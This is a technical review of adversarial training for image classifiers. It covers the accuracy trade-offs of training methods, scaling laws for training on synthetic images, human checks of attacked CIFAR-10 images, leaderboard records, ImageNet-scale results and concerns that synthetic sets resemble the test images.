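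By the same threshold, if the robust network gets an unaltered image wrong by a margin of less than 0.25, a fully confident ordinary network can correct the error. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on unaltered images. *MixedNUTS*, by Bai and colleagues (2024), adjusts the robust network's outputs to widen this difference in confidence, without further training.

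According to Bunzel, this method loses 4.27 points of clean accuracy relative to the best ordinary classifier, the smallest loss of any CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255. That implies a clean accuracy of 95.23 per cent, about 2 points above the best WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. The comparison favours the mixture, which runs two networks for every image. Mixing can be combined with synthetic images, because the robust network can be trained on them.

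### Trade-off methods from 2026

Wang, Ye and colleagues look for unnecessary attacks in adversarial training. They focus on boundary samples, which are images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255. In a test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reducing the attacks on these images barely affected robustness, and an appropriate reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

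The method, RAAT, attacks boundary samples less strongly. It also makes two differently cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The loss then penalizes any difference between the network's prediction for this blend and its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This encourages predictions to change smoothly between the copies.

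The improvements are small. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 83.69 per cent clean and 47.94 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 82.92 and 46.74 for plain PGD training. With a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 50.96 to 51.76 per cent, but clean accuracy hardly changed, from 87.49 to 87.54. On CIFAR-100, RAAT raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by about half a point and did not improve its clean accuracy.

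By convention, these experiments use no additional data, so they don't show whether RAAT would improve a network trained on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, training the same architecture with a million synthetic images gives much higher clean and robust accuracy than RAAT does.

Hou and Liu report a much larger gain in clean accuracy, but most of it depends on information that a defender wouldn't normally have. Their network takes the attack budget $\epsilon$ as a second input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. They train it at budgets from 0 to 8/255, using unattacked images more often than images attacked at any single strength. The following figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

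| Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.09 | 0.00 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 |
| Hou and Liu, given the true budget each time | 93.85 | 45.16 |
| Hou and Liu, always given 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 |
| Hou and Liu, always given 0 | 93.85 | 11.68 |

The third row shows almost no loss of clean accuracy because someone tells the network when an image is safe. With that information, a defender could simply use the ordinary network for safe images and score 95.09 per cent. In the usual test, the defender doesn't know whether an attack has taken place, so the relevant row is the one where the input is always 8/255. There, the gain in clean accuracy over plain PGD training is 3.4 points instead of 9.8.

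Even this smaller gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18 reached 53.3 per cent robust accuracy against a similar PGD attack, 10 points more than Hou and Liu's PGD-trained network. Hou and Liu used the same learning-rate schedule that Rice and colleagues had used when they found severe robust overfitting.

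## How far more compute and better images can go

Wang and colleagues used EDM images to train a WRN-28-10 to 67.31 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A WRN-70-16, with about seven times as many parameters, reached 70.69 per cent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much further the same method could go. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

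### What a training run costs

Adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per image as ordinary training. Each of the ten PGD steps needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass that takes a similar amount of compute, so the steps together are equivalent to 20 forward passes. Predicting on the unaltered image takes one more. The TRADES loss then needs two forward passes and a backward pass equivalent to four, which brings the total to 27, compared with three for ordinary training.

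For a WideResNet with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ images, counting repeats, Bartoldson and colleagues found that

$$\text{operations} \approx 7822\,N D$$

to within 1 per cent in all their runs. The constant is large partly because a convolution applies the same weights at many positions in the image. The WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters and processed about 100 million images, so its training took about $2.1\times10^{20}$ operations. At the speed that Wang and colleagues measured for a WRN-28-10, that is roughly 140 days on one A100 GPU.

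### A formula with image quality in it

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They used almost every image only once. The images came from EDM with five different numbers of sampling steps and from two newer generators, PFGM++ and DG (discriminator guidance), and their FID ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. With the fitted constants, the second of their three formulas is

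$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and the second is due to the limited number of images. The third is a floor that remains however large the network and the number of images become. Worse images raise this floor. They also shrink the second term, so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

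A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy against PGD:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For the WRN-70-16 and images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to 0.733, which gives a robust accuracy of 70.8 per cent.

The data term is larger than the network term, which suggests that the network was too big for its number of images. If we hold compute fixed and minimise the loss predicted by the formula, the best choice is about 93 million parameters and 287 million images. The predicted loss falls to 0.728, which corresponds to a gain of another 0.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, using the same compute, and it gained 0.9 points. The table compares the formula with this run and with their largest one.

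| Network | Parameters (millions) | Images processed (millions) | Operations | Predicted, PGD (%) | Measured, AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 267 | 100 | $2.1\times10^{20}$ | 70.8 | 70.69 | 93.25 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | about 340 | $2.1\times10^{20}$ | 71.2 | 71.59 | 93.11 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 500 | $1.4\times10^{21}$ | 73.6 | 73.71 | 93.68 |

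Accuracy against this PGD attack is usually about a point higher than against AutoAttack, so the formula underestimates robust accuracy by roughly a point. One likely reason is that all three runs mixed in original CIFAR-10 images, while the runs used to derive the formula had only synthetic images.

The success of the WRN-82-8 is better evidence for the formula than the fit is. Bartoldson and colleagues had excluded from the fit all runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, because the smallest networks did worse than the formula predicted. The recommended setting is in that region, so the formula could easily have failed there.

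The WRN-94-16 set the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with seven synthetic images for every original. The synthetic images came from a set of 300 million distinct ones. Clean accuracy rose much less than robust accuracy. At 93.68 per cent, it is about 2.5 points below that of an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, and an ordinarily trained network as large as the WRN-94-16 would probably score higher than the WRN-28-10.

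Another run trained on 300 million synthetic images, each used once, and no original photographs. It reached 71.7 per cent robust and 93.27 per cent clean accuracy, both slightly higher than the figures for Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16. With enough good synthetic images, a classifier can therefore be trained without the original photographs, although the generators still depend on them.

### When poor images stop helping

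The second formula fits badly when it has to cover the worst images, those from five EDM steps. The third formula handles them by letting poor quality limit the benefit of more data:

$$L = \frac{6.0}{N^{0.24}} + \Big(\frac{7000}{D} + (0.007\,\mathrm{FID})^{0.6/0.22}\Big)^{0.22} + 0.52 + 0.04\ln(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

Inside the large brackets, $7000/D$ shrinks as the number of images grows, but the FID part doesn't. Once $7000/D$ is smaller than the FID part, more images hardly reduce the loss. Setting the two equal gives the number of images at which this happens. The results are rough because the published constants are rounded.

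| Generator | FID | Images at which the two parts are equal |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 0.3 million |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 4 million |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 28 million |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 440 million |
| DG, 20 steps | 1.65 | 1.3 billion |

Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as overfitting that starts sooner on poor images. With more data, the predicted loss levels off while the network keeps learning details of the synthetic images that real ones don't share. The predicted loss never rises, so this isn't robust overfitting in the usual sense.

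### The predicted plateau

With perfect images and unlimited compute, the second formula falls to its floor of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8 per cent on the straight line. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible. With images as good as DG's, the same calculation gives a limit of about 84 per cent.

The height of the plateau is uncertain. The third formula has a loss floor of 0.52 with perfect images, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87 per cent, and its limit with DG's images is only about 79 per cent. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also doubtful at such low losses, because the networks behind it had losses above about 0.7. The line would give an impossible accuracy of 126 per cent at a loss of zero, so it must bend somewhere. If it bends before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is lower.

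The slow approach to the plateau is more certain because it already appears in the measured runs. Halving the part of the loss that scaling can remove takes about 365 times as much compute, according to the second formula. That would raise the WRN-94-16's robust accuracy by 5 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect images, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. This estimate is very sensitive to the target. The rounded constants give 88.7 per cent for $10^{30}$ operations, and a target 0.7 points lower would need about one-eightieth of the compute. Either amount is far more than is practical for a dataset of tiny pictures.

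### Attacked images that people get wrong

A limit below 100 per cent makes sense if some attacks change what an image shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of their team labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

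An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently made the image look like a recognisable object of that class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent. This is close to the predicted plateau, but it is weaker support for the prediction than it looks, partly because there were few raters and they knew the project. Their accuracy was also about 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the unaltered images wrong. Some of their errors therefore come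 from small, blurry photographs rather than from the attack.

The attacks also targeted the network rather than the people. An attacker who could search for changes that fool a particular person might lower that person's accuracy much further, so the 90.46 per cent figure does not measure human robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the WRN-94-16's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. This favours that network, because only the images it got wrong were checked. Attacks on another network could make different images invalid.

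Even so, the study weakens the assumption that a budget of 8/255 can't turn an image of one class into an image of another. It also suggests that networks may learn from doubtful labels, because one of its examples, a horse, looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. But 1,902 of the 2,629 errors were on valid images, so invalid images don't explain most of the network's errors.

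### Why progress is slow

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion about compute by another route. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the architecture, loss, number of attack steps and length of training. Some runs used a million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues had released. They then took the best robust accuracy at each level of compute and fitted

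$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

By this formula, ten times as much compute raises robust accuracy from 60 per cent to only 61.4, while electricity use and carbon emissions rise about ninefold. From 73.7 per cent, the gain is 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 under the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. This difference is to be expected, because Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images and so couldn't use extra compute to train on new ones. Their formula also has no upper limit on accuracy, so it can't predict a plateau.

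Robust accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs with synthetic images than in those without. In the runs without synthetic images, accuracy varied a good deal with the loss function and with weight averaging. Adding the images made these choices matter less and network size matter more.

Their attempt to reproduce an earlier result shows why small differences between papers are hard to interpret. With the published settings for a WRN-70-16 and a million DDPM images, they reached 59.92 per cent robust accuracy instead of the reported 63.58. They wrote the training code from scratch and checked it carefully, but never found the cause. The 3.66-point gap is larger than the gain the WRN-94-16 made over the previous record with seven times the compute.

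Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why robustness remains difficult. They start from random noise and change the pixels until a network gives some class a probability above 0.9, then measure how many independent directions such images vary in. For an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about ten by the same measure.

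A set of images that spreads in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any given photograph, so a small change to the photograph is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those whose sets spread in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy, as this explanation predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the sets spread in far more directions than photographs do. Synthetic images may help only slowly because they resemble photographs, and training on them does little to directly change the network's answers on other kinds of images.

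The evidence is a correlation, though, and the fixed threshold of 0.9 could account for some of the pattern. On test images, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent, while ordinary networks often give it more than 95. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident cases for a robust network but routine ones for an ordinary network.

### The leaderboards since 2024

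The WRN-94-16 still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first that June. The leading entries on both CIFAR leaderboards depend on synthetic images. The robust accuracies below, taken from Croce and colleagues, are the lowest that any attack has achieved against each model.

| Leaderboard and rank | Entry | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
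|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | WRN-94-16, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | WRN-82-8, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | WRN-70-16, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 75.13 | 42.25 |

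MeanSparse alters the features inside a trained network. The modified network scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10, below the score of the unmodified network. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, a modified WRN-70-16 held the record for robust accuracy at 71.07 per cent until 2024, when the record rose by 2.64 points. It hasn't changed since, and the CIFAR-100 record hasn't changed since 2023. The leaderboard may be part of the reason. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded that the leaderboard's code had last changed in March 2025. But the most robust vision transformer of Huang and colleagues, from 2026, is also 1.68 points below the record. Its clean accuracy is 1.45 points higher than the record-holder's, so clean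 accuracy has improved more recently than the robust record.

### What to spend a budget on

The second formula roughly estimates what each kind of improvement would require. The table starts from Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 with 100 million images processed and an FID of 1.65.

| Change | Compute for training | Predicted gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, more images (93 million parameters, 287 million images) | Same | 0.4 |
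| Twice the parameters | Double | 0.7 |
| Twice the images | Double | 1.2 |
| Images with an FID of 1.0 | Same | 1.2 |
| Perfect images (FID of 0) | Same | 3.5 |

For a network of this size, more images are a better use of compute than more parameters. Moving to a smaller network gains little robust accuracy, but the finished classifier needs only about a third of the compute to run. An even smaller network can make sense if the classifier will be used heavily. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10 per cent more training compute to reach the same loss, if it trains on slightly more than twice as many images.

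For a tenth of the budget, about 14 GPU-days, the formula gives an optimum of 30 million parameters and 89 million images. That is close to a WRN-28-10 trained for 1,800 epochs, so Wang and colleagues' long runs were already near the best use of their compute.

With poor images, generated by EDM in five steps, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the optimal network size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the optimal number of images as the 0.27 power. With PFGM++ images, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43. Most of any extra compute should therefore go into the network when the images are poor, but adding sampling steps first would usually take less compute. At EDM's speed with 20 steps, generating 300 million images takes about 110 GPU-days, compared with roughly 970 for training the WRN-94-16.

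A better generator is the most valuable improvement in the table but also the hardest to get. Going from EDM's FID of 1.82 to DG's 1.65 adds only about 0.3 points by the formula, and no existing generator has an FID of zero. The formula also measures quality by FID alone, so it can't reliably compare generators of different kinds. For a single classifier, the sensible order is to use the best released images, choose a network that suits the compute, and then use any remaining compute for more images. Developing a new generator makes sense mainly for a group that will train many classifiers on its images.

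## Moving to TinyImageNet and ImageNet

Almost all the evidence so far comes from images of 32×32 pixels. ImageNet photographs at 224×224 have 49 times as many pixels and cover 1,000 classes, so a generator has much more to learn. Synthetic images still help on larger datasets, but most of the experiments showing this also use photographs from outside the benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much the synthetic images contribute.

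### TinyImageNet and what the generator saw

Wang and colleagues tested two EDM generators on TinyImageNet. One was trained only on TinyImageNet's training images, and the other on all of ImageNet. The table compares their results with those of two runs by Gowal and colleagues. Every classifier is a WRN-28-10, each synthetic set contains a million images, and robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at 8/255.

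| Generator | Generator trained on | Original share of each batch (%) | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 400 | 51.56 | 21.56 |
| EDM | TinyImageNet only | 40 | 400 | 53.62 | 23.40 |
| DDPM | ImageNet | 30 | 800 | 60.95 | 26.66 |
| EDM | ImageNet | 20 | 400 | 65.19 | 31.30 |

The EDM trained only on TinyImageNet adds about 2 points each to clean and robust accuracy. The one trained on ImageNet adds 13.6 points to clean accuracy and 9.7 to robust accuracy.

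The larger gain must come mainly from what the images show, because less repetition can't explain it. Both runs repeat images far less than the baseline, which uses each original 400 times, but only one of them gains much. With the TinyImageNet generator, training uses each original 160 times and each synthetic image 24 times. With the ImageNet generator, it uses each original 80 times and each synthetic image 32 times.

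ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs of each TinyImageNet class, while TinyImageNet has 500. The ImageNet generator was therefore trained on about two and a half times as many photographs of the relevant classes, as well as photographs of 800 other classes. These extra photographs are external data that reaches the classifier through the generator. If the generator's training photographs included any of TinyImageNet's test images, the result would also be somewhat too high.

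Finding out what the generator contributes would require training a classifier directly on the roughly 256,000 ImageNet photographs of those 200 classes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. If that worked as well, the generator would only be an indirect way of adding photographs. The quality of the generator seems to matter, since EDM images led to 4.6 points more robust accuracy than DDPM images in half as many epochs, even though both generators were trained on ImageNet.

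It is less clear why the generator trained only on TinyImageNet helps so little. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 photographs per class, yet a million EDM images raised a WRN-70-16's robust accuracy there by 8.7 points, so a shortage of photographs doesn't explain the result by itself. TinyImageNet's images are larger and cover twice as many classes, which may make them harder to generate well from so few examples. The smaller classifier used on TinyImageNet may also have had too little capacity to benefit.

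### Vision transformers on small images

Most work on CIFAR uses WideResNets, but vision transformers are common on ImageNet. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize a cat's ear separately in each position. A transformer has fewer such assumptions built in, so it usually needs more data.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues tested whether synthetic images could supply that data. They used the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released, from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10. They first varied the share of original images in each batch for a ViT-B/2 trained for 1,000 epochs. Robust accuracy here is measured against PGD-40.

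| Original share (%) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 80 | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 50 | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 20 | 94.17 | 73.52 |
| 10 | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 0 | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Synthetic images add about 17 points to both clean and robust accuracy, considerably more than they add for a WideResNet. Some of the gain in robust accuracy probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting. Wu, Song and colleagues always tested the final checkpoint, so early stopping might have substantially improved the run without synthetic images. Once synthetic images make up most of the batch, the original images hardly matter. Removing them entirely lowers robust accuracy by only 0.2 points compared with the best mixture.

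They then trained larger networks for longer, with original images making up 20 per cent of each batch. The robust accuracies below were measured against AutoAttack at 8/255. ViT-L/2 is a larger transformer with the same patch size.

| Network | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
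| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

When trained for equally long, ViT-B/2 is only 0.6 points more robust than the WRN-70-16, but it needs slightly more than half the compute to classify an image. The largest gain comes from training for 10,000 epochs. At the speed Wu, Song and colleagues report, this takes about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

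The long run also gives some evidence about robust overfitting. It used each original image 2,000 times but each synthetic image only eight times, and its final checkpoint was 2.8 points more robust than the 2,000-epoch run's. Repeating the originals this often did no obvious harm, as in Wang and colleagues' 2,400-epoch run. However, the team didn't select a best checkpoint, so a small drop in robustness from the best checkpoint to the last could have gone unnoticed.

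The adversarially trained ViT-L/2 comes close to the clean accuracy of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it is only 0.4 points below Wang and colleagues' ordinarily trained WRN-28-10. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 82.45 per cent, 2 points above the ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, with 44.07 per cent robust accuracy. But an ordinarily trained ViT-L/2 might score much higher if trained for as long on the same images, so adversarial training may still reduce clean accuracy.

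Both robust accuracies are higher than the records on RobustBench, but they come from the team's own AutoAttack runs.

### ImageNet with four million synthetic images

Huang and colleagues ran one of the few controlled comparisons on ImageNet. They used ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits images into patches of 16×16 pixels. They started both from the weights of DINOv3, a family of networks that other researchers had trained without labels on a much larger collection of photographs.

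They then trained all the weights adversarially for 100 epochs, using TRADES with $\beta = 10$, three PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They generated 4 million synthetic images of 256×256 pixels with LightningDiT, a diffusion model for ImageNet. LightningDiT, too, relies on more than ImageNet, because its developers trained its image encoder to match the features of a large pretrained network.

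The table gives means over three runs, in per cent. "Alignment" is the extra loss that matches the classifier's features to those of the diffusion model. The last column shows results against a kind of attack not used in training, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.

| Network | Added to adversarial training | Clean | Robust, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | Robust, $\ell_2$ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Nothing | 71.91 | 49.40 | 40.01 |
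| | Synthetic images | 74.40 | 54.34 | 43.54 |
| | Alignment | 74.53 | 51.77 | 44.65 |
| | Both | 76.30 | 56.42 | 47.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | Nothing | 73.75 | 51.62 | 53.26 |
| | Synthetic images | 74.67 | 54.88 | 50.75 |
| | Alignment | 76.23 | 52.95 | 55.41 |
| | Both | 76.86 | 55.53 | 55.81 |

Synthetic images raise robust accuracy by 4.9 points on ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 on ViT-B/16, several times the variation between runs. Clean accuracy rises by 2.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. These gains are smaller than those on CIFAR-10.

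Alignment by itself improves clean accuracy more than the synthetic images do, but it improves robust accuracy less. Most of its benefit remains when training includes synthetic images. On ConvNeXt-B, it adds 2.6 points of clean accuracy without them and 1.9 with them, whereas on CIFAR-10 the benefit fell from 4.6 points to 1.2. The claim that the two methods complement each other therefore has better support on ImageNet, where alignment lengthens training by about 13 per cent.

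The results for $\ell_2$ attacks are less consistent. Synthetic images make ConvNeXt-B more robust to these attacks but lower ViT-B/16's accuracy under them by 2.5 points. The ViT-B/16 runs with synthetic images varied by about a point, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain. Better resistance to the attack used in training therefore doesn't guarantee better resistance to others.

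#### How much comes from pretraining

Both networks were pretrained on many photographs outside ImageNet before adversarial training. Huang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 from random weights, and it reached 70.69 per cent clean and 48.06 per cent robust accuracy. They compare it with the DINOv3 run that used synthetic images and reached 74.67 and 54.88 per cent. If the two runs differ only in their starting weights, pretraining adds 4.0 points of clean accuracy and 6.8 of robust accuracy. The robust gain is about twice what synthetic images add to the pretrained network.

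Synthetic images might help more without pretraining, as alignment does. Alignment adds 2.2 points of robust accuracy to the network trained from random weights but only 0.7 to the pretrained one. Testing this for synthetic images would require training from random weights both with and without them.

Pretrained features didn't work as a replacement for those of the diffusion model, however. When Huang and colleagues aligned the classifier with features from DINOv3 or two other pretrained networks, training collapsed within a few epochs. Cutting the weight of the alignment loss to a twelfth of its usual value didn't prevent this. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks, unlike a diffusion model, never learned to keep their features stable when the image is noisy.

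#### A stronger baseline without a generator

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports 56.3 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 for networks with more than 80 million parameters, about the size of ConvNeXt-B. The method needs no generator. It combines heavy data augmentation, 250 to 300 epochs of training, and a few small convolutions in place of the network's usual first layer.

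That is 2 points higher than Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with synthetic images and practically equal to their result when they add alignment. Their runs were much shorter, so synthetic images may still help on ImageNet, but the comparison suggests that their baseline of 49.40 per cent could be improved a lot by other means. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of synthetic images shrank by a third when the baseline used CutMix and weight averaging, and it could also shrink on ImageNet with a stronger baseline.

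### A billion real photographs

Researchers can collect more real images instead of generating synthetic ones. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues did this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, using a method they call AdvXL. Their largest run used DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web, roughly a thousand times as many as ImageNet.

Adversarial training at this scale would normally take far too much compute, so AdvXL splits it into two stages. In the long first stage, the network trains on images shrunk to 112×112 pixels, with a single attack step. A much shorter second stage uses full-size images and three attack steps.

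The AdvXL team tested this schedule with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone. Shrinking the images in the first stage cut the compute to a quarter and lowered accuracy against 20-step PGD from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent. Without the second stage, accuracy against the same attack was only 39.3 per cent.

Web images have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL converts each caption into a list of numbers with a text encoder in the style of CLIP, a system that learns to match images with text. The encoder stays fixed while the image network trains. The attack changes an image so that it matches its own caption less well than the other captions in the batch, and the network learns to match the changed image to its own caption. The trained network can then classify an image by comparing the image's features with those of the class names.

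The largest AdvXL network, a transformer with a billion parameters, reached 71.0 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet against AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Although it trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it also beat the best earlier networks trained the same way by 14.2 points under $\ell_2$ attacks.

These gains don't come from the photographs alone, because the networks were also larger than earlier ones, which had at most about 200 million parameters. Comparing the 71.0 per cent with Huang and colleagues' 56.42 per cent therefore doesn't show whether real or synthetic images work better. A fair test would train the same network twice for the same time, once on real images and once on an equal number of synthetic ones.

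More real data also brings diminishing returns. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2 per cent. These attacks, such as masks and image corruptions, don't use the network's gradients and are much weaker than AutoAttack. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to adversarial training.

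### Scaling synthetic images on ImageNet

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, studied the effect of enlarging both the synthetic set and the network on ImageNet. They describe the gains from earlier attempts as limited and report 71.54 per cent robust accuracy against AutoAttack for their method.

If this figure is for the usual budget of 4/255, it is half a point higher than AdvXL's. That would be a remarkable result for synthetic images, but it wouldn't show that they can replace a billion web photographs if either the generator or the classifier's starting weights were trained on a similarly large collection. The figure also combines the effects of more images, a larger network and changes to the training procedure.

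Their runs also showed that synthetic images don't always prevent overfitting at this scale. The training loss began to swing up and down, and the network then overfitted to the attacks. Wu, Huang and colleagues proposed changes to the training strategy to reduce the problem.

This is surprising, because ImageNet runs tend to be short. In a 100-epoch run like those of Huang and colleagues, the network sees about 128 million images, counting repeats, so it sees each of 4 million synthetic images at most 32 times. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to fall only after the network had seen each image roughly 100 times.

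If Wu, Huang and colleagues repeated their images this rarely, repetition is unlikely to be the main cause of their overfitting. The oscillating loss suggests unstable training instead, in which case adding more images might not help. Anyone training on ImageNet with synthetic images should therefore compare the best and final checkpoints, even if the synthetic set seems large enough.

Ordinary training on ImageNet has had a related problem. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) reports that Azizi and colleagues found a ResNet-50 became less accurate than one trained only on real photographs once they added more than 4.8 million synthetic images. It attributes this to a lack of variety, because they had fine-tuned their generator on ImageNet, which made its images more alike. With deliberately varied backgrounds, objects and styles, accuracy did not fall even with synthetic sets as large as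 ten times ImageNet.

The accuracy falls with the size of the synthetic set rather than the length of training, so this isn't robust overfitting. The drop is consistent with the scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-10, in which poor images limit how much a network gains from more of them. It also suggests that closely imitating ImageNet may be the wrong goal for a generator if doing so reduces variety.

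## Checking that the gain is real

A million synthetic images raise the robust accuracy of an early-stopped WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by about 9 points. Nearly every such figure comes from the same 10,000 test photographs and the same type of attack, and often from a single training run. So part of a gain could be specific to those photographs or that attack, or could come from random variation between training runs.

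### Likeness to the test images

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that large synthetic sets may inflate scores on the leaderboard. They compared synthetic and test images by their features rather than their pixels. Two photographs of red lorries can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar features.

By this measure, synthetic sets were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training photographs were. Robustness improved most on the test images with the highest similarity scores. Pan and colleagues achieved robustness comparable to that from the full synthetic set by training on a small fraction of it, such as the 1 per cent most similar to the test images. They conclude that classifiers in effect train on near-duplicates of test images, and that current benchmarks may overestimate how robust these classifiers are on new images.

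They think a generator that produces enough images will naturally produce some that resemble any given test photograph, and they don't claim that anyone put test images into the training data. A rough calculation supports their view. If images vary in $d$ independent directions, the distance from a test image to the nearest of $N$ random images shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$. With $d = 10$, the nearest neighbour in a set of 50 million images is about half as far away as in a set of 50,000.

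#### Whether likeness means leakage

Test data leaks when information about the test images reaches the classifier before the test. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set can pass on only what the training photographs reveal about the test images. Its images should therefore be as close to new photographs of the same kind as to the test images. A classifier that benefits from this closeness should be just as robust on the new photographs, in which case the benefit would be real generalisation.

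The 1 per cent experiment is different because it uses the test set to choose the most similar images, so the resulting robust accuracy isn't a fair estimate for new photographs. The result shows which synthetic images matter most for these 10,000 test images, but not that a classifier trained on the full set has an unfair advantage.

The result also needs a comparison with a random 1 per cent of the images. One per cent of 50 million is 500,000. In the 400-epoch runs of Wang and colleagues, training on 500,000 images not chosen for their similarity to the test set came within 2 points of training on 50 million. One per cent of a million is only 10,000, and a comparable result with that few images would be much more surprising.

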